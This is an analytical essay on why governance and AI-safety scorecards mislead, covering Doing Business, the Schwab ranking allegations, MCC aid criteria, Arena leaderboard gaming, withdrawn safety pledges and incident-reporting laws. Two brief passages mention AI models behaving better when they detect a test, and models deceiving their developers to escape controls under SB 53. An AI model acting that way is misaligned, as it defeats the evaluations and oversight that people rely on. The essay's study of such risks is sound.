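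It is too early to know whether governments will reform as eagerly for B-READY. The Bank has published only two editions, and they cover different numbers of countries. Firm surveys are slow and expensive, which is one reason the Bank has added countries in stages. The main finding so far, from the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 report*, will be familiar to critics of earlier indices. Nearly all economies with young workforces score below the global median, and most of those economies are poor.

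### The allegations against Klaus Schwab

The World Economic Forum has faced similar accusations, but there is much less public evidence because the Forum has not released its investigators' findings. Klaus Schwab, who founded the Forum and led it for over five decades, resigned in April 2025 after anonymous whistleblowers accused him of misconduct. The Forum's board hired Homburger, a Zurich law firm, to investigate.

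In July 2025, the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* published what it described as preliminary findings. According to Nairametrics' *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab accused of manipulating global rankings* (2025), the newspaper reported a 2017 email in which Schwab asked a colleague to delay that year's Global Competitiveness Report. India had ranked poorly, and Schwab allegedly wanted to avoid straining relations with Modi. He also allegedly advised against raising the United Kingdom's ranking because Brexit supporters could use it.

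Business Today's *'Even West is complaining now'* (2025) repeats *The Telegraph*'s claims that a draft had the United Kingdom rising from seventh to fourth and that Schwab told staff the country "must not see any improvement". The Forum's published ranking put the country eighth.

The published figures neither confirm nor refute this. *UK slides down global competitiveness rankings* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2017) reported that the United Kingdom's score rose from 5.49 to 5.5, but the country still dropped one place and finished behind Hong Kong and Sweden. The Netherlands came fourth with 5.66, so the United Kingdom would have needed about 0.15 more points to take that place.

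This change is larger than it seems, because an indicator with 1 per cent of the weight can alter the total by at most 0.06 points, even if it moves from the lowest score to the highest. The few small adjustments that moved China in Doing Business would not have been enough. If the draft really ranked the United Kingdom fourth, a large part of the calculation must have changed, either for the United Kingdom or for its rivals. Interference, a correction to the survey data or a different method could each explain the change, and only the draft and its data could show which did.

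In 2022, Schwab also allegedly showed a draft of the report to an official from a country whose rank had fallen, and suggested that the Forum not release it. The Forum never published the report, citing uncertainty about the pandemic.

Schwab denied all the allegations and filed a criminal complaint over the claims that had led to his resignation. Lazarus (2025) reports in *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab and his wife cashed in* that Schwab also accused the board of breaking an agreement to keep the investigation confidential. The board condemned the leaks and promised to rely only on the facts the investigation established.

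On 15 August 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that the investigation was over and that there was "no evidence of material wrongdoing by Klaus Schwab". It mentioned minor irregularities from blurred lines between his personal contributions and the Forum's operations. It did not mention the rankings, so readers could not tell whether the investigators had rejected the ranking allegations, confirmed them or considered them too minor to include.

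In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents from the investigation. Statement's *Klaus Schwab Wants to Force His Way Back into the World Economic Forum* reports that the lawyers' findings included the claim that Schwab had held back an improvement in Britain's rank. The findings also reportedly described the official who saw the 2022 draft as coming from a Southeast Asian country. NeoFeed, which summarised the same documents, lists "violations of data integrity" among the findings. Ghosh reported for Reuters that Schwab's representative declined to comment and that the Forum did not immediately respond.

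If these accounts are accurate, the board knew of findings about the rankings and left them out of its statement. But the accounts are press summaries of documents the public cannot read, and Schwab denies the conduct they describe. The World Bank published its investigators' report, so anyone can see which figures its staff changed and by how much. Users of the Forum's 2017 ranking have no such information, so they cannot correct for interference even if they believe it happened.

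### Aid by scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives large grants, called compacts, to poorer countries it judges well governed. It uses governance scores more formally than almost any other institution. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, its scorecard has 22 indicators. According to PolicyRisk's *MCC Tweaks Country Aid Scorecards* (2025), a country generally has to pass at least 11 of them. It must also score at least 25 out of 60 for personal freedom, and pass either the control of corruption indicator or a specified alternative.

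The Millennium Challenge Corporation has guarded against several known problems. It takes its indicators from other organisations, so a government cannot raise its score simply by lobbying the agency's staff. It publishes each country's scorecard and invites public comment on its rules for 30 days. It also compares countries only with others of similar income because countries with higher incomes per person tend to perform better, as its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) explains.

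#### What happens near the pass mark

Any pass mark treats two nearly identical countries very differently if one falls just above it and the other just below. On most indicators, a country passes if it scores above the median of its income group. If a country scores 0.1 points above the median for control of corruption, and we assume a standard error of 0.15 points, there is about a one in four chance that it really belongs below the median.

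Counting the indicators passed causes a similar problem. A country might clearly pass nine indicators, clearly fail nine and be so close to the median on the other four that each result is a coin toss. It would need to pass two of those four to reach the required 11. Five of the 16 equally likely combinations give it fewer than two passes, so it would fail the scorecard almost one year in three without any change in how it is governed.

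Liberia is close to this position, at just one indicator above the minimum. Verity Online News' *Liberia Records Progress in MCC FY2026 Scorecard* reports that the country passed 12 indicators, up from 11 the year before, and calls this notable progress.

In fiscal year 2026, the lowest income group ended at a national income of $2,155 per person. A country that grows above that level has to compete with richer countries and may fail indicators that it passed before. Because the pass mark for an indicator is usually the group's median, about half of each group fails it however much everyone improves.

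The agency softens these effects in two ways. It offers smaller grants, called threshold programmes, to countries that do not yet pass. Tonga was approved for one in August 2025 (Saldinger, 2025, *MCC board approves projects, terminates others at much-anticipated meeting*). The board also considers more than the scorecard when it chooses among candidates. In December 2025, it selected Ecuador as eligible to develop a compact.

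That discretion protects countries from an unlucky score, but it weakens the promise that good governance will earn a grant. The agency describes its purpose as advancing American economic and strategic interests, which may favour some well-governed countries over others. Because the scores use other organisations' data, the agency cannot alter them, but it can change the scorecard's criteria and accept lower scores. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* reports that the new rules loosened key criteria, notably on corruption.

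It is hard to tell how much reform the scorecard has caused. Liberia's celebration of one extra indicator shows that governments and newspapers pay attention to the scorecard, but not that anyone changed a policy because of it. The agency also used some Doing Business indicators, so a country that made it quicker to register a company might have wanted American aid, a better rank or more companies. Comparing countries just above and just below the pass mark would show what the grants achieve, since luck largely decides which side they fall on. It would not show whether the hope of a grant had led to reform, because both groups had the same hope.

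### Three mechanisms of failure and their remedies

These cases involve three problems that affect forecasts differently: pressure on the publisher, reforms aimed at the indicator, and false precision at a threshold. Pressure on the publisher makes only a few countries' scores wrong, so the effect may barely show up in a study of all countries. Reforms aimed at the indicator can weaken the whole index over time, because a high score comes to mean that a government is good at earning points. A threshold gives small errors in the scores serious consequences, though it does not change the scores themselves.

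| What goes wrong | How outsiders could detect it | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the publisher | Recalculate the scores from public data | Written rules and independent audits | Governments learn exactly what earns points |
| Reforms aimed at the indicator | Ask the people whom the reform should help | Measure practice as well as law | Surveys are slow, and governments may influence the answers |
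| False precision at a threshold | Compare the margin of error with the distance to the pass mark | Let officials look beyond the score | Officials can favour their friends |

The remedies can conflict. Strict rules would have stopped Djankov from removing Azerbaijan's reforms on suspicion, but they would also have forced the Bank to credit a reform that a government had faked. Officials who were free to use their judgement could discount the faked reform and correct an unlucky result near a pass mark, but the Bank's staff also used judgement to raise China's rank by seven places.

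Averaging several years of scores avoids some of this conflict, because it requires no discretion and gives governments no new information. In the corruption example, if each year's errors were independent, a three-year average would reduce the standard error from 0.15 to about 0.09. The chance that the country's true score was below the median would fall from one in four to about one in eight. The gain would be smaller in practice, since experts who misjudge a country one year tend to misjudge it the next. A country that had just improved would also wait longer for its grant.

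## Where reliance on AI scorecards fails

No law or contract appears to depend on a company's grade in the AI Safety Index or any similar scorecard. People use these scorecards mostly as news and as a source of questions to ask, so they rely on them more loosely than the Millennium Challenge Corporation relies on governance scores. That limits the damage a wrong grade can do today, but we can already see how the scorecards can mislead.

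### Who uses the scorecards

Journalists are the most visible users. Axios covered the summer 2026 AI Safety Index partly as a story about which companies had risen, fallen or failed. The trade press presents the index to corporate buyers, with reservations. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the index more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for choosing a product, and tells purchasing teams to ask suppliers for current test results, incident procedures and explanations of any changes to their safety commitments. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that any buyer has chosen a supplier by its grade.

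Investors seem to care more about capability. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that investors, the media and the public use published test results to decide which models are most useful, and warn that these results are often hard to check.

Insurers must put a price on risk, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they set premiums using test scores for the particular system a customer runs. A developer's grade would help much less. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so most customers would have one of the same three grades.

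Officials have used the scorecards mainly as a source of ideas. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Foundation Model Transparency Index influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Legislators could borrow the index's questions without making any company's obligations depend on its score.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Capability rankings attract more attention than safety grades, so developers have more reason to game them. The best-documented case involves Arena, a voting site then called Chatbot Arena. A distorted Arena leaderboard could also affect the AI Safety Index, which uses Arena's rankings to help choose which companies to grade.

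Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes and 243 models. They found that developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions that Meta entered between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google entered in the same period. They found none from university laboratories.

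This practice can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each version's score depends partly on luck in the votes and the developer publishes the score of the luckiest one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The margins of error on those scores were about 21 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 random draws averages about two typical errors above the true value, so a developer that entered 27 identical copies and published only the highest score could expect that score to be about 22 points too high.

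Real versions of a model also differ in quality, which increases the gain from choosing among them. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally in their internal tests. The two scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them.

The size of the overall advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The site's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the published model.

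LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. In 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises, and LMArena was defending its own site.

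LMArena's reply deals better with lucky scores than with developers choosing which version to release. If a developer tests 27 versions and releases the one that voters like most, new votes will confirm that voters like it. The score then accurately measures popularity on the site, but readers who take it as a measure of general quality will be misled. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for skipping this point, and argued that the public could have learned something useful from the unpublished scores about how well each developer was doing.

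Meta tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 for conversation and entered it on the leaderboard in April 2025, where it came second. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

Developers can also train their models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all users' questions, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 per cent. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters.

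If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would remove most of the luck from the score, but none of the advantage of choosing the version voters prefer. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time.

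Safety tests have a related weakness, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

### When a company says nothing

Outside graders often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives an idea of how large this problem is.

For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues sent 13 companies their provisional scores and invited corrections. On average, the companies clarified or updated their answers to about 19 of the 100 questions, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Its practices are unlikely to have changed much in those weeks, so most of the increase probably came from explaining them better.

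Graders also miss public information. Six of the 13 companies had not submitted a report, so the researchers searched for their disclosures by hand and had an AI agent do the same search independently. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions, and it missed material that they had found on an average of 8.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents, uses "None found" when it has no information and "None" only when it has confirmed that a feature is missing. A letter grade does not show this distinction, so a buyer who sees an F cannot tell whether the reviewers found bad practices or no information.

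Companies can also avoid being scored by declining to take part. Wan and colleagues approached 23 developers and did not score ten of them. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers scored Anthropic and xAI without their cooperation because they considered them too important to omit, so refusing is more likely to keep a company from being scored if it is less prominent in AI.

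Mistral, which came last in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which controls to add. This is a fair complaint about grades that depend on how a model behaves in use, since the developer doesn't control that. It is a weaker defence of Mistral's failure to publish a safety framework, because a developer can still explain how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

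### Pledges that companies take back

A company can also earn a better grade for a promise it later withdraws. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 report describes how four companies retreated from their pledges to pause.

Anthropic replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also weakened its own. Companies have a reason to make a pause depend on their competitors, since a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But if each company will stop only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them stopping.

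The reviewers criticised Anthropic most sharply, and one wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, and its overall score fell by only 0.01 points. Its framework was still the most detailed of the nine, and improvements elsewhere may have offset the loss. But someone who followed only the overall score would not have known that Anthropic had dropped one of its most important commitments.

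Reading the companies' own announcements only partly solves the problem. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and compared the actual changes with those each company reported. Seventy-five per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where a company had published an account of its revision, the account did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even in general terms.

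Companies were also less open about changes that weakened a commitment. Their accounts left out or blurred 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that could speed up research substantially, such as by doubling its rate. The new version removed the example of doubling, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

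The figure of 75 per cent leaves out 173 new commitments. Together with the commitments that companies strengthened, these slightly outnumber the 230 that companies weakened, removed or relocated, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking. A third of the new commitments came from Meta's 2026 revision. Zhu also used versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, to do much of the coding and to check it, and no second person coded the changes independently. The AI coders' results matched well on what had changed but less well on how clearly a company had announced the change.

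### Grades that go out of date

Zhu recommends that anyone who scores a framework name the version and rescore it after each revision. No AI scorecard is updated that often. In December 2026, the latest grades in the AI Safety Index still described the companies as they were in early June, before the break-ins came to light and Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes even longer to produce. In May 2025, companies chose the models to be scored, and the results came out that December. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had released newer flagship models. After such a delay, a score for one model's tests may describe a product that few customers still use, though a score that depends on lasting features, such as whether a company has a bug bounty, may still be accurate.

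Developers can also change a model without giving it a new name. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a scorecard for such changes, covering nine developers and seven companies that host their models. Its questions include whether a provider keeps a log of changes and whether outsiders can match a published safety test to the version now in use. If they can't, a buyer cannot tell whether the test still applies.

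### Have the scorecards changed what companies do?

If rankings work mainly by pressuring companies to improve their grades, outdated grades are less of a problem, provided companies make real improvements to raise them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and a company can answer a survey without making anything safer. The practices that the Institute has tracked across several editions are a better test of whether the pressure works.

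Whistleblowing policies have improved a little. In the summer 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it did so after journalists reported on the restrictive agreements it made departing staff sign. A year later, Anthropic had also published its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed some details of theirs. California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't require companies to publish their policies, so pressure from the index and other campaigns may have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

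A published policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats its staff. The Institute's reviewers rated Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Doing Business had the same weakness when it scored a country's laws without measuring what happened to firms.

The evidence is clearer for safety frameworks, because we can check when companies published them. Five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index have one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the first index came out in late 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, but both had promised at a summit in Seoul the previous May to do so by then. So the index probably didn't cause any of the five to adopt a framework.

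Among the companies without a published framework, Z.ai is the best test of the index's influence, because the Institute has graded it in every edition. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the latest survey, but it still has not published a framework despite repeated low grades.

Laws seem to have had more effect on what the existing frameworks contain. The Institute connects the latest round of updates to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate compliance document follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. But the law did not make revisions easier to follow. It requires a company that makes material changes to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to list each change. In their accounts of revisions, companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of the changes made before the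 law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent of those made afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so the increase may be due to chance.

#### The rise and fall of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the more modest aim of encouraging developers to share more information (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023), so its influence is easier to see. It is now in its third edition.

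| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The increase in 2024 is the best evidence that any AI scorecard has changed what companies do. In their reports to the researchers, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. This information earned three smaller developers about half their points. Some companies also set up internal procedures for answering the questions. The index clearly led to more disclosure, though a company could earn many of these points by describing what it already did.

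After these gains, the average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had also rewritten most of the index. They kept only nine questions the same, added 55, and made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a developer used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Under the new version, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

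Lower participation also reduced the average. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not submit them averaged 25. But participation cannot explain the whole fall, because scores also dropped at companies that submitted reports in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

The stricter rules alone don't easily explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon, because all four companies faced the same new questions, though those questions may have suited some companies better. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The safest conclusion is that disclosure got worse at some companies, by an amount that can't be determined from the two editions.

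IBM moved the other way and scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a ranking can push companies towards the average without encouraging them to go much further.

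European rules do not yet explain these differences. Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher on average than the others, but only 4 points higher when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues think the code came out too late to affect how much companies disclosed in 2025. It will become harder to separate the code's influence on disclosure from the index's, because one of the index's leaders also helped write the code.

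### Legal duties to report incidents

A law can require companies to report information that scorecard publishers can only request. California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving advanced models.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
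| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm | The European AI Office |

These duties avoid one of the scorecards' worst problems, because a careful company no longer looks bad for reporting what others keep quiet. But their value depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

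The break-ins of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, so SB 53 probably did not require the companies to report them unless a model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The EU code is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by December 2025. The AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

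A reporting deadline also does little if nobody looks for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in.

Even complete reports would not immediately help a buyer or an insurer, because California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from comparing those companies. Trout and colleagues want governments to require public disclosure of severe incidents, as American regulators already do for cyberattacks on listed companies. For less serious events, they propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

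### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts who work within a company can look for problems that it has missed or would not have published. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

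OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access could fill several gaps in the AI Safety Index. An evaluator with access to internal records can check official statements that the Institute has to take on trust. The Institute's reviewers also complained that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI's outside testing had finished only after its staff had used a model widely. Evaluators already inside a company can examine a model before its staff use it widely.

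AI evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners, however. A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may inspect, and the regulator can punish it for what they find. METR and the others depend on agreements that the companies chose to make. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again next year may hesitate to publish a damaging report, even if the company has no right to stop it. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits under a law called SB 315, though the law's effect will depend largely on how strictly the state enforces it.

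Embedded evaluators also can't replace a ranking for comparing developers. They examine different questions at different companies, and redactions may remove the details needed for a comparison. So far, the arrangements cover the two companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received failing grades and did not answer the Institute's survey, have announced nothing similar, although outsiders know much less about what happens inside them.
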